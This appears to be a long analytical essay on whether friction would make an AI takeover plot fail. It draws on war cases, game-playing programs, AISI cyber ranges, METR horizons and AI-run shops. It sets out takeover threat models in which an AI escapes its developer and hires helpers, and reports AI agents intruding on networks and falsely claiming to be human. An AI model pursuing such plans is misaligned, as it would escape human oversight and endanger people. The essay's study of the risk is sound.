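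The ground offensive did not achieve its aim of destroying the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, by holding them in Kuwait while two army corps swung round from the west. The Marines, who had watched the Iraqis fight badly in late January, replanned their part to reach Kuwait City in three days. The Army kept to a plan that allowed seven to ten days for the western attack. It started that attack some hours early but halted one corps for the first night. The Iraqis began to withdraw on the second night. By the fourth day, General Norman Schwarzkopf, the commander, did not know where his leading units were, and much of the Guard got away.

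A better planner could have prevented some of this, because the evidence that the Iraqis would collapse quickly was available to the Army as well as the Marines a month before the offensive.

### Germany's 1940 campaign as a yardstick

To see whether friction has shrunk over time, Watts compares the 1991 Gulf War with the German conquest of France and the Low Countries in May 1940. In both campaigns the winner surprised the loser about the direction of the main attack. French commanders still expected it further north on 13 May, a few hours before German tanks crossed the Meuse. In 1991 the Iraqis seem not to have noticed two corps moving hundreds of miles west. Both losers then reacted so slowly that Watts likens each campaign to a chess game in which one player gets two moves for each of the other's. Both winners also let a large force escape. In 1940 the Allies evacuated about 338,000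 soldiers from Dunkirk.

He infers from these similarities that the magnitude of friction may have barely changed in half a century. The inference is weak because he compares the gap between the two sides, which could stay the same while both sides' friction fell, and because he chose the two campaigns for their similarity. By his rough estimate, the gap in speed of decision was slightly wider in 1991.

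The comparison also suggests, though he does not stress it, that an able planner may not need better sensors to outwit a well-informed opponent. Germany had no satellites or radar aircraft, but it gained a similar advantage by choosing a plan that made the enemy's information wrong. It sent its tanks through the Ardennes, a wooded region that the French believed tanks could not cross in force.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

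In the summer of 2002, the US Joint Forces Command tested a style of war that depended on superior information. Commanders were to study the enemy as a system, strike the points that mattered most and win quickly. The exercise, Millennium Challenge 2002, cost $250 million, according to the National Security Archive (2024). The scenario was set in 2007, and the American side, Blue, had several weapons that did not yet exist in 2002. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded Red, the enemy force. His secret account, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), became public only in 2024, with parts blacked out, eleven years after a researcher requested it.

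Van Riper assumed that Blue could intercept anything electronic. He sent his most sensitive orders by courier, and his control towers used flashing lights instead of radio calls to launch planes. He gave subordinates general instructions and trusted them to work out the rest. The officers running the exercise assumed that Red would turn to mobile and satellite phones once bombs had cut its other links, although Blue's own database described how Van Riper worked.

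Blue also had warning of Van Riper's plan. On 15 July its analysts noted that Red's aircraft seemed to be practising to hit a valuable ship with many weapons at almost the same time. On 26 July Red flew a rehearsal with two thirds of the planned aircraft, and Blue did not react. Van Riper then struck first, attacking a fleet of 16 ships, according to the news site OODA Loop.

An experienced naval officer judged the damage. The controllers ruled that only four ships had sunk, none of them a major warship or a troop-landing ship. According to Van Riper, they had worked backwards from the smallest fleet Blue needed to carry on. Someone later found that a fault in the simulation had prevented Blue's missiles from shooting down air-launched missiles. After discounting every hit by air-launched missiles, the naval officer took only one ship off his list of losses.

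From 29 July, the exercise director gave orders directly to Red's staff. Red's air defence crews had to switch on their radars and absorb Blue's attacks. When Blue could not get good odds against the garrisons of four disputed islands, the controllers had two of the garrisons surrender. Blue's sensors never located the Red commander, even though his position was in the simulation from 1 August, so the controllers scripted his whereabouts until his planned death on 9 August.

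Van Riper's account gives only one side, and he was angry about how the exercise ended. The controllers had a practical reason to continue, because real troops were waiting to take part. Red's task was probably easier in some ways than it would have been in a war, because couriers in an exercise do not get lost or killed on bombed roads. The exercise cannot show who would have won. But Blue failed to act on warnings in its own files and failed to find one man who avoided the telephone, and neither failure depends on the disputed rulings.

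Van Riper's method matters more to the AI argument than the result does. An AI directing a plot would rely on electronic communication far more heavily than he did, so it could hardly copy his method, though the people it was plotting against could.

### Networks in Iraq, 2003–05

When the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, many of its vehicles carried transmitters that showed their positions on other units' screens. John Garstka, an early theorist of networked warfare, told AFCEA that this improved information sharing ten- to a hundredfold. He gave no measure for checking this figure. But if he is even roughly right, the invasion force had largely solved the problem of knowing where its own units were, which Schwarzkopf had faced 12 years earlier.

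Garstka also admitted that enemy positions were much less clear than friendly ones, partly because the two were shown on separate networks, and that this caused some of the commanders' main difficulties. The admission is credible because Garstka championed networks. An advancing unit could know where its neighbours were and still run into Iraqi troops that nobody had reported. Friendly vehicles are easy to track because their crews, unlike the enemy, want others to find them, as did the officer with the beacon on the Iranian mountain in 2026.

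The networks also broke down. The Army's first Stryker brigade, a force of wheeled armoured vehicles built around digital communications, went to Iraq in 2003. Army analysts complained that its command systems were slow, overheated, needed repairs and worked badly with other systems, according to Nextgov's *A rough ride for battlefield systems* (2005), which draws on a leaked report.

RAND (2007) assessed the network's value by comparing two Stryker brigades with the 101st Airborne Division, which had limited digital equipment. All three units had operated in the same northern provinces of Iraq between 2003 and 2005, but the enemy and the population changed over that time, and later units could learn from earlier ones. The work had also changed from fighting an army to keeping order, which has no exchange ratio to measure. Differences between the units could have come from the network, the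 date or the soldiers' experience, and three units are too few to separate these.

The invasion itself went quickly. More than a year after the main fighting ended, Watts praised how American forces had performed in it but thought it "far from clear" that the United States would achieve its aims. Finding and hitting targets faster had helped defeat Saddam Hussein's army, but it was no guide to turning that victory into a stable country.

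### How much the gains are worth

In the air trials, better information cut losses by two thirds to three quarters for the same number of kills, but there are no such precise figures for the Gulf War or Iraq. As an illustration, the same reductions can be applied to the twenty-stage plan described earlier, in which each stage fails 5% of the time. If better information removed two thirds of those failures, the plan's chance of success would rise from 36% to 71%. If it removed three quarters, the chance would rise to 78%.

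Gains of that size are unlikely throughout a complex plan. The data link corrected one kind of friction, not knowing what one's own side was doing, and friendly pilots were willing to supply the missing information. It would not have thinned the cloud over Baghdad or revealed Iraq's hidden uranium plants. For stages that depend on what an opponent is concealing, the 1991 nuclear sites are a more realistic guide, and the coalition missed more than half of them.

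The trials also left out much of the danger and exertion that Clausewitz emphasised. A pilot who "died" over Nevada could fly again, so he had less reason to panic, freeze or break off early, and a two-minute fight in a simulator involves little danger or exertion. This could bias the results in either direction, and trials with volunteers can't settle which. Frightened crews may make poorer use of a screen full of information, but they may also suffer more from being surprised, which would make the screen more valuable.

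The JTIDS crews also needed an accurate picture for only a few minutes, against opponents who had no chance to study the link and look for ways to jam it or feed it false tracks. Iraq, by contrast, had ten years between the raid on Osirak and the Gulf War to work out what foreign analysts would look for.

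## Tests of AI systems on hidden information and long tasks

In the data-link trials, pilots of similar ability fought with unequal information. AI researchers have run the reverse experiment for years, using games in which both players know equally little but one reasons much better. These games isolate how much reasoning ability helps against the fog of war. In other tests, AI systems must finish long chains of steps, and in a few trials AI agents, programs that act on their own over many steps, have run real shops.

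### Poker and the luck of the deal

Poker has hidden information, because players conceal their cards, and chance, because the deal is random. Programs have been beating professionals at no-limit Texas hold'em since about 2017, but proving it took a great many hands. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) describes the first match between a program and professionals at this game, in which Claudico played four professionals for 80,000 hands. Claudico lost by more than 0.09 big blinds a hand (the big blind is the larger of two compulsory bets). Professionals consider 0.05 a sizeable margin, yet the result was only on the edge of statistical significance. It took 120,000 hands against four top professionals to show clearly that a later program, Libratus, was better.

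A simple model explains why. Suppose the better player wins *w* big blinds per 100 hands on average, and the results of each block of 100 hands vary with standard deviation *σ*. After *N* blocks, the chance that the better player is ahead is

$P = \Phi\left(\dfrac{w\sqrt{N}}{\sigma}\right)$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Strong professionals win about 5 big blinds per 100 hands, according to *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026). If *σ* is 100, which is an assumption, such a player is ahead 56% of the time after 1,000 hands, 69% after 10,000 and 94% after 100,000. *Playing the Player* (2025) fits this picture. It reports swings of up to 18 big blinds per 100 hands within stretches of 10,000 hands, and recommends 50,000 to 200,000 hands before anyone trusts a result.

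A bigger gap in skill shows up in fewer hands. The company GTO Wizard reports that its program beat Slumbot, the 2018 computer champion, by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands. On the same assumption, a player with that advantage is ahead 73% of the time after 1,000 hands and 97% after 10,000.

Researchers can also remove much of the luck from the measurement. *DeepStack* (2017) describes a poker program that played 33 professionals, who were each supposed to play 3,000 hands. A statistical method estimated how much of each result came from the cards and subtracted it. After this correction, the program's margin was more than 20 standard deviations from zero. The correction makes the measurement more precise, but the money a player wins or loses still depends on the cards dealt.

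Someone with a single chance to seize power is like a poker player with a few hands left, because even a large advantage in skill guarantees little in so few tries. But a poker player can limit losses by folding a weak hand, and a planner who can abandon an attempt early without being noticed can do the same.

### Chess with hidden pieces

Fog-of-war chess has hidden information but no element of chance. Each player sees only the squares that her own pieces could move to, so she may unknowingly move her king into danger. A player wins by capturing the enemy king. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) presents Obscuro, the first program to beat the best humans at the game.

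Obscuro keeps a list of every position that fits what it has seen, usually up to a million of them. Before each move, it picks a few hundred at random and searches ahead from them. It looks for a strategy that would hold up even against an opponent who knew the strategy, so it sometimes chooses between moves at random to avoid giving anything away. It plays well on average across the places the hidden pieces might be, without discovering where they are.

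Programs have had comparable results in two other games. In Stratego, players secretly arrange their pieces before the game starts. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced DeepNash, a program that learned by playing against itself. It ranked third among expert players on the Gravon website and won nearly every match against other programs, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program for an online strategy game with hidden information. The program finished first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month trial and beat the two strongest humans.

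| Game | Program's opponent | Games | Program's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog-of-war chess | Previous best program | 1,000 | 85% | 83–87% |
| Fog-of-war chess | Human players of varied strength | 100 | 97% | 92–99% |
| Fog-of-war chess | Top-ranked human | 20 | 80% | 58–92% |
| Generals.io | One of the two strongest humans | 256 | 74% | 68–79% |
| Generals.io | The other | 50 | 64% | 50–76% |

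The top-ranked human won a fifth of his games against Obscuro, in a match that gave him a night to study the first ten. No human could hope to do that against a top program in ordinary chess, where nothing is hidden, so hidden information seems to protect the weaker player. It is unclear how many of those games even a perfect player would lose, because Obscuro is not perfect and ran on consumer hardware.

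Extra thinking time helped Obscuro less and less. Zhang and Sandholm played versions with different time limits against each other. Doubling the time from a sixteenth of a second to an eighth gave the slower version a score of 56%, while doubling it from eight seconds to 16 gave only 52%. On the rating scale that chess players use, the gains from eight doublings, or 256 times as much thinking time, add up to about the margin by which Obscuro beat the top human. Replacing its method of judging positions with a crude one lowered its rating by slightly more than that. Knowledge of the game thus helped as much as a very large amount of extra calculation. A planner attempting something that nobody has tried would have plenty of time to calculate but little such knowledge.

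The games are also easier than war because the rules never change, the pieces never break or disobey, both players start with equal forces, and the programs can practise almost without limit. The Generals.io simulator runs more than 40 million frames a second on one graphics chip, whereas the Eagle Claw force never rehearsed its whole plan.

### Thirty-two steps in a row

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, measures long chains of steps directly. It builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network and takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the company Anthropic,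 became the first to finish. It succeeded in three attempts out of ten. A newer version of the same model then finished six out of ten, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 three, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, the compounding formula would run backwards to give the chance of success at each step:

$p = P^{1/32}$

A 30% success rate overall implies a success rate of about 96.3% per step, and a 60% rate implies 98.4%. The failure rate per step would therefore have more than halved, from 3.7% to 1.6%, between two versions of one model. But each version had only ten attempts. Three successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate between 11% and 60%, and six out of ten with one between 31% and 83%, so chance may account for part of the improvement.

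The steps were probably not equally hard either. Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps in its first ten attempts. Three of those attempts reached step 32, so the seven failures must have averaged about 18. If every step had been equally risky and each attempt had ended at its first failure, they should have averaged about 12. Seven failures are a small sample, but they suggest that the model almost always completed the easy steps and often failed at a few harder ones. It also got stuck on one part of another range, Cooling Tower, which the newer version finished in three of ten attempts.

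The reason an agent fails matters for the AI argument. If it fails through random slips, a longer plan is always riskier. If it fails because one step is beyond its ability, adding ten easy steps adds little risk, and a slightly more capable agent may go from failing to succeeding nearly every time.

By the summer of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 were close to completing The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. AISI had meanwhile spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December AISI announced that two had. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest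 cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 76%, but a plan with 32 independent steps would need more than 99% reliability at each step to reach even a 76% success rate.

### What the ranges leave out

The Last Ones had no active defenders or defensive software, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. They could therefore retry a failed step, which is usually not possible in a secret operation. AISI also gave the models access to the network at the start. The models had a large computing budget, and they completed more steps on The Last Ones when they used more of it.

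Zero Energy was harder, but it still differed from a defended company in several ways that Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists. The range ran automatic protection on its machines, but no person or AI system responded to the attack. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and turned off some of the Windows protections for technical reasons. The network was small and had no real users. A configuration mistake also let the models start closer to the protected systems than AISI had intended. However, AISI thinks better tools or a bigger budget would improve the models' results.

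GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. That is too slow to outpace an alert security team, but cheap enough to repeat many times. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who wrote that the results are no evidence that a model could evade a capable team. He also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

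Results on real products are less one-sided. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges on real software and hardware, 39% of the hard ones and none of the hardest group. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 14% of the easy ones and 17% of the hard ones. On a separate test of whole attacks, which includes recovering from failures along the way, GPT-6 Astra averaged 59% and GPT-5.6 Sol 27%, so the failure rate fell by a little under half, from 73% to 41%.

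### Time horizons and reliability

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, records how long skilled people take on each of over 200 tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to a model's success rate at each length. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. METR (2026) put it at about three and a half minutes for GPT-4 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes, although METR corrected a mistake in its method that March. METR now warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable. Only five of its 31 longest tasks have measured human times, and the rest have estimates.

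A plan with many stages needs a success rate far above 50% at each stage. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is much shorter. Suppose a hypothetical model has a 50% horizon of five hours and an 80% horizon of half an hour. If METR's curve, plotted against the logarithm of task length, kept its shape at higher reliabilities, the model's 95% horizon would be about two minutes. Even with stages that short, the twenty-stage plan described earlier would probably fail. METR has not measured reliability that high, which would take many more tasks, so the two-minute figure is only an illustration.

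The curve may exaggerate the problem, because failures are not spread evenly over tasks of the same length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports, for example, that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Results on AISI's range followed the same pattern. A planner who knew which tasks GPT-5 could do reliably could build a plan from those, if the goal allowed it.

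METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. Adapting to mistakes is the feedback control that theorists of friction recommend, and it makes long plans less fragile. However, METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. The models did worse on messier tasks, which are more like real plots.

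### Shopkeeping

In *Project Vend*, Anthropic and a start-up called Andon Labs had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The model chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers, while people did the physical work. The shop lost money. Among other mistakes, the model told customers to pay into an account that did not exist, sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, and did not accept a customer's offer of $100 for soft drinks worth $15. Employees talked it into giving discounts, and it resumed them within days of announcing that it would stop. For about a day, it also claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

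The follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), covers a second phase with newer models and better tools, in which loss-making weeks largely disappeared. One of the most effective changes was a rule that the agent had to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Adding a second agent as manager helped less. The manager approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused. Anthropic points out that the two agents shared blind spots because the same model ran both, which means that a single weakness can cause both to fail.

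Customers could still fool the agent. One employee convinced it that a colleague named Mihir had won an election to be the shop's chief executive. Another nearly got both agents to sign a contract for future delivery of onions, which American law forbids. These customers looked for weaknesses as an enemy would, but only part-time and for fun.

Later shops had simpler problems. *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (SFist, 2026) reports that an agent that had fitted out a San Francisco shop and hired its staff failed to schedule anyone for opening day in April 2026, then found someone at the last minute. In Stockholm, an agent named Mona, running on Google's Gemini, obtained permits and opened a café, then ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the café took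 in $5,700 in sales and spent over $16,000 within about a month. Some days Mona ordered the bread too late. A member of the Andon Labs staff thought it forgot old orders once they no longer fit into the text the model could consider at one time.

The Stockholm café run by the AI Mona had still not become profitable by November, though some of its spending went on setting up. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, reports fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in. Plenty of cafés with human managers also fail, and nobody ran an identical one for comparison, so Mona's errors are better evidence of its ability than the café's losses.

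### Intrusions outside the laboratory

AI-run intrusions have also succeeded outside simulations. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By December, The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) listed recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Engadget reports that one such attack disabled some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions for days. These cases don't give a success rate, because most failed attempts go unnoticed or unreported. The term "AI-assisted" also doesn't specify how much of the work people did.

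### Which failures have shrunk

| Source of friction | Where the tests met it | Change as models improved |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Hidden pieces and cards, prices the shop agent had not checked | Large, where an agent could calculate the odds or look up the fact |
| Unpredictable events | The deal in poker | None in the luck itself, though a more skilled player needs fewer hands to overcome it |
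| Physical breakdown | One Zero Energy run lost to infrastructure trouble | Hardly tested |
| Human and organisational limits | Forgotten orders, an invented payment account, an unstaffed opening day | Considerable, with help from tools and checklists |
| Opponent's reaction | Expert players, mischievous customers | Large in games, modest in the shop, untested on the ranges |

The fourth row fits the category loosely, since a machine does not get tired or frightened. But a model that forgets last week's order causes the same trouble as an exhausted quartermaster, and the trouble comes from the planner's limits. Newer models and better tools have also reduced these failures faster than the others. The sceptics' third premise, that greater cognitive ability leaves much of the cause of failure in place, therefore looks weak for this kind of friction.

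The argument about friction looks stronger for chance and breakdown, but mostly because there is little evidence against it. Game pieces don't suffer mechanical failures, and people did the physical work in the shop tests. The tests therefore provide little evidence of how an AI would cope if a lorry broke down or a hired driver lost his nerve.

AI systems have had mixed results against opponents. Programs now beat the best humans at deceiving and outguessing an opponent when rules limit what either side can do. The shop agents faced people who could say anything, and a made-up election fooled one of them. Those agents ran on models from 2025, and later ones may be harder to trick. The cyber ranges had no active defenders. AISI says it plans to add them, along with real-time incident response, which would show whether the models can still finish when someone notices them halfway.

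## Estimating how often an AI's intricate plan would fail

Nobody has a record of AI systems trying to seize power, so forecasters can't count how often such attempts fail. They can instead estimate the chance of success in two ways: take the success rate of similar human attempts and adjust it for a more capable planner, or split the plan into stages, estimate each stage's chance of success and multiply. Both methods have led people to badly wrong estimates.

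### Starting from a base rate

The adjustment is easiest to make with odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If human planners succeed with probability *p*, and greater ability multiplies their odds by *k*, the abler planner succeeds with probability

$P = \dfrac{kp}{kp + 1 - p}$

The table applies this to three success rates from the historical record, with two invented values of *k*.

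| Reference class | Human planners | Odds three times better | Odds ten times better |
|---|---|---|---|
| American covert regime change, Soviet bloc | 13% | 31% | 60% |
| American covert regime change, all targets | 39% | 66% | 86% |
| Coups | 50% | 75% | 91% |

The estimate depends about as much on the choice of reference class as on the choice of *k*. An AI that already ran much of a government's computer systems might resemble coup plotters, who start with offices, soldiers and inside knowledge. An AI hiding from its developer on rented servers is more like a foreign agency trying to work through strangers in a hostile state.

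People who fear an AI takeover often prefer to compare it to the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru. Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro each brought down an empire with a few hundred soldiers and a modest advantage in weapons and organisation. Their victories show that a small force can sometimes take over a large state. But this comparison uses only men who won, just as McRaven's collection used raids that succeeded. Cortés and Pizarro also had help from local allies and epidemics.

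The value of *k* is even harder to defend, because the datasets on coups and covert operations don't include how able the planners were. American covert operations succeeded about as often in the last decade of the Cold War as they had on average, which suggests that practice did little to improve the odds. But practice is different from cognitive ability, and all the planners in these datasets were human.

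### Multiplying the stages

The correct formula for a plan with required stages $A_1$, $A_2$, $A_3$ and so on is

$P = P(A_1) \times P(A_2 \mid A_1) \times P(A_3 \mid A_1, A_2) \times \cdots$

where the bar means "given that". The figure for each stage has to assume that all the earlier ones worked. Nobody disputes this arithmetic. The trouble comes from the numbers people put into it, and Yudkowsky calls the usual result the multiple-stage fallacy.

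His example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, and so at most a 2% chance overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures still implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put the nomination at 75%. Silver's figures for the last two stages should have allowed for the fact that a candidate who had passed the first four was clearly much stronger than he had assumed. The original 2% may still have been a fair judgement, since Trump surprised many people.

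The same mistake is easy to make about AI. Suppose an AI system has escaped its developer's control, earned money and hired helpers without being stopped. Either the system is very capable or its opponents are not paying attention, and in both cases the next stage of its plan is more likely to work. Forecasters may accept this in principle and still adjust too little, because an imagined surprise changes people's minds less than a real one.

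Some listed stages turn out to be unnecessary. Silver's sixth stage was a fight at the party convention, which never took place because Trump had already won enough delegates. Other stages are necessary, but the forecaster divides them too finely. Most people avoid extreme probabilities, so they give every stage a middling chance, however small the stage is. Four stages with an 81% chance each give 43% overall. If each is split in half, the eight stages should get 90% each, which still gives 43%. A forecaster who splits the stages but still gives each one 81% gets 19% overall. A sceptic who wants a low answer therefore has a motive to keep splitting.

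Forecasters can also forget that people recover from failures. In the April 2026 rescue in Iran, the transport planes never took off again from the airstrip. Anyone listing the mission's stages beforehand would have included that takeoff, yet the mission succeeded without it. The risk at each stage should therefore cover only failures that the planner can't repair or work around.

Jeff Kaufman defends the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*. Yudkowsky had called Kaufman's estimate of the chances of cryonics (freezing people at death in the hope of reviving them later) a "ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. Kaufman replied that each of his figures assumed success at the earlier stages, as a footnote explained, and that he had wanted cryonics to work. He admitted that his first version had so many catch-all entries that it gave a 75% chance of failure for "other reasons". But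 he thinks writing out the steps protects people from the planning fallacy, the habit of expecting one's own projects to go better than such projects usually do. Businesses also use the method to predict how many of the people who see an offer will buy, and Kaufman says it works much better than guessing the total.

Each figure in a takeover plan is a guess, whereas a business can measure how thousands of customers behave at every step. Kaufman's point about the planning fallacy still applies to takeover stories, which can make a plan sound easy by leaving out dull steps, such as getting a reply from a laboratory.

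Base rates are a rough check on these guesses. If every American covert operation had eight independent, equally hard stages, a success rate of 39% would mean that each stage failed 11% of the time. For operations against the Soviet bloc, each stage would have failed 23% of the time. A forecaster who gives each of eight stages a 40% risk of failure is predicting success less than 2% of the time. That is far below the CIA's record against the Soviet bloc, its strongest opponent, so the forecaster should have a reason for it.

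### An illustration with eight stages

Take a plan with eight independent stages, each of which would fail 10% of the time under a human planner. The 10% is an invented figure. As with the earlier twenty-stage plan, let greater ability remove a share *r* of the failures:

$P = (1 - 0.1(1 - r))^8$

This gives 43% if ability removes none of the risk, 66% if it removes half and 92% if it removes nine-tenths. The gap widens if the stages are riskier to begin with:

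| Risk per stage, human planner | Ability removes none of it | Ability removes half | Ability removes nine-tenths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 66% | 92% |
| 20% | 17% | 43% | 85% |
| 30% | 6% | 27% | 78% |

Two people can therefore agree about the number of stages and the difficulty of each but disagree about whether the plan would work, mostly because they disagree about *r*, the reducible share of friction. The higher the starting risk, the larger *r* has to be. If each stage starts with a 10% risk of failure, ability needs to remove only 17% of the failures to make the plan more likely than not to succeed, compared with 72% if the risk is 30%.

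The benefit of ability also depends on which failures it removes. Suppose six of the eight stages each fail 2% of the time and the other two each fail 30% of the time. The plan again succeeds 43% of the time. Removing nine-tenths of the risk from the six easy stages raises that only to 48%, while doing the same for the two hard stages raises it to 83%. An AI that wrote flawless software and kept perfect accounts would therefore gain little if the hard stages were getting two generals to change sides.

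### What the investigated failures suggest

The cases give very different values of *r*. Of the three helicopters that Eagle Claw lost, two could probably have continued if their crews had known facts that other Americans already had. If two-thirds of the failures in the eight-stage plan were reducible, it would succeed 76% of the time. In the three failed hostage rescues of 2014, the captors had moved the hostages or noticed the rescuers coming, and information already on file would not have helped much. If all failures were like those, the plan would still succeed only 43% of the time. The Bay of Pigs doesn't fit the formula, because the best thing an able planner could have done was cancel the invasion.

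On this evidence, the reducible share is large when an operation fails through confusion on its own side and small when it fails because of what the opponent did. A takeover would probably have more failures caused by the opponent, particularly in its later stages, when governments knew about it.

Investigations also tend to make failures look more preventable than they were. The Eagle Claw reviewers knew that the mission had met dust and a false rotor-blade warning, so they could list the precautions that would have dealt with them. In April 1980 the planners faced hundreds of possible dangers and could not have taken every precaution, because each one took time, used aircraft or made the mission harder to keep secret.

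The neglected facts about the helicopters were also in American files. An AI working for the Pentagon could perhaps have read them all in an afternoon, but one plotting against the Pentagon would first have to steal them, which adds a stage to its plan.

### Who expects friction to persist

Elkus's essay in The New Atlantis contains no figures, but it implies a low value of *r*, because he regards other people as the greatest source of friction. In one of his examples, the Covid-19 pandemic, American public health agencies, universities and charities had enormous combined knowledge and computing power but still failed to get much of the public to wear masks. He accepts that these bodies didn't act with one mind, but says neither would an AI that had to work through many scattered systems. He adds that much of the data an AI would use to study people is fake, because fraudsters generate false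 users and clicks for money. The AI's human opponents would have deceptive software too.

The mask example is weaker evidence about a plot than it looks. A mask campaign needs most of the population to comply every day in public, whereas a plotter needs a few willing helpers and can pass over everyone who refuses, as long as none of them reports the approach. The example is more relevant to what would follow a successful plot, when the AI would have to make hundreds of millions of people obey.

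Barak and Edelman's *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* argues that unpredictability limits how much greater ability helps with long-term goals, such as running a country. Engineers can check a bridge design before anyone builds it, but nobody can judge a national strategy with confidence until someone has carried it out. Greater ability helps a lot with short-term goals like designing a bridge, but over longer periods it is subject to the limit that Heninger and Johnson described for the weather, beyond which even the best forecast is no better than a rule of thumb. Barak and Edelman imagine a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers competing against a firm run entirely by AI, and they doubt that the all-AI firm would have much of an advantage.

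*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* gives a further reason why extra ability stops helping. The number of possible futures grows exponentially with the number of steps a planner looks ahead, and so do the resources needed to consider them. If every step can turn out in three ways, ten steps have about 59,000 possible outcomes, twenty have about 3.5 billion, and each further step triples the computing power needed.

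Barak and Edelman support their claim with Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests. Heads of companies with at least 250 employees scored 0.85 standard deviations above average, which would put a typical one ahead of about 80% of men. Doctors scored 1.2 standard deviations above average, ahead of about 88%. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%.

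These scores are limited evidence that ability matters little. Companies also choose their heads for ambition, charm and connections, so the average would be moderate even if ability helped a great deal. Heads of the larger companies outscored heads of firms with 10 to 24 employees by nearly half a standard deviation, so ability seems to count for something. Differences among Swedish conscripts are also a poor guide to the difference between people and a machine far more capable than all of them.

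Barak and Edelman also argued that compounding failures make long tasks hard to learn. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and learns from the rewards. If one action in twenty leads to a dead end, the system gets through 20 actions 36% of the time but through 100 actions less than 1% of the time, so on the longer task it hardly ever has a success to learn from. They wrote when GPT-3 was a leading language model and reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games. Developers have since made reinforcement learning a standard part of training, and models can now finish much longer tasks, so the obstacle was smaller than it looked.

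In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasting and persuasion have a high "irreducible error" and that people are already close to the limit. They make the testable prediction that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, particularly teams with simple tools, at forecasting elections and similar events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

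*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, describes these predictions as "now-falsified or soon-to-be falsified". Whether that is right about persuasion depends on the test. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss an experiment in which an AI tried to persuade people to give a £20 bonus to charity, and they object that people often give to charity anyway. The objection is fair, but an intricate plot might not need the kind of persuasion they have in mind. A driver or laboratory technician who doesn't know what the job is for can help a plot for ordinary wages. An AI could also beat the best human forecasting teams by a clear margin and still often be wrong, so refuting the forecasting prediction would not by itself show that *r* is large.

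Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power, and they want people to limit the power of AI systems, for example by giving each one only the access it needs, auditing it and installing automatic cut-offs. In Clausewitz's terms, these measures deliberately create friction. Defenders can therefore partly determine how likely an AI's plan is to fail at each stage.

### Predicting the winner without the moves

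Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), reject stage-by-stage estimates. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a short answer on the book's website, they compare a superintelligence to the chess program Stockfish. They could easily predict that Stockfish would beat them, but not which moves it would make, since that would take a player at least as good as Stockfish. They expect that as AI systems acting in the real world become more capable, people will find it harder to predict what the systems will do but easier to predict that they will achieve their goals.

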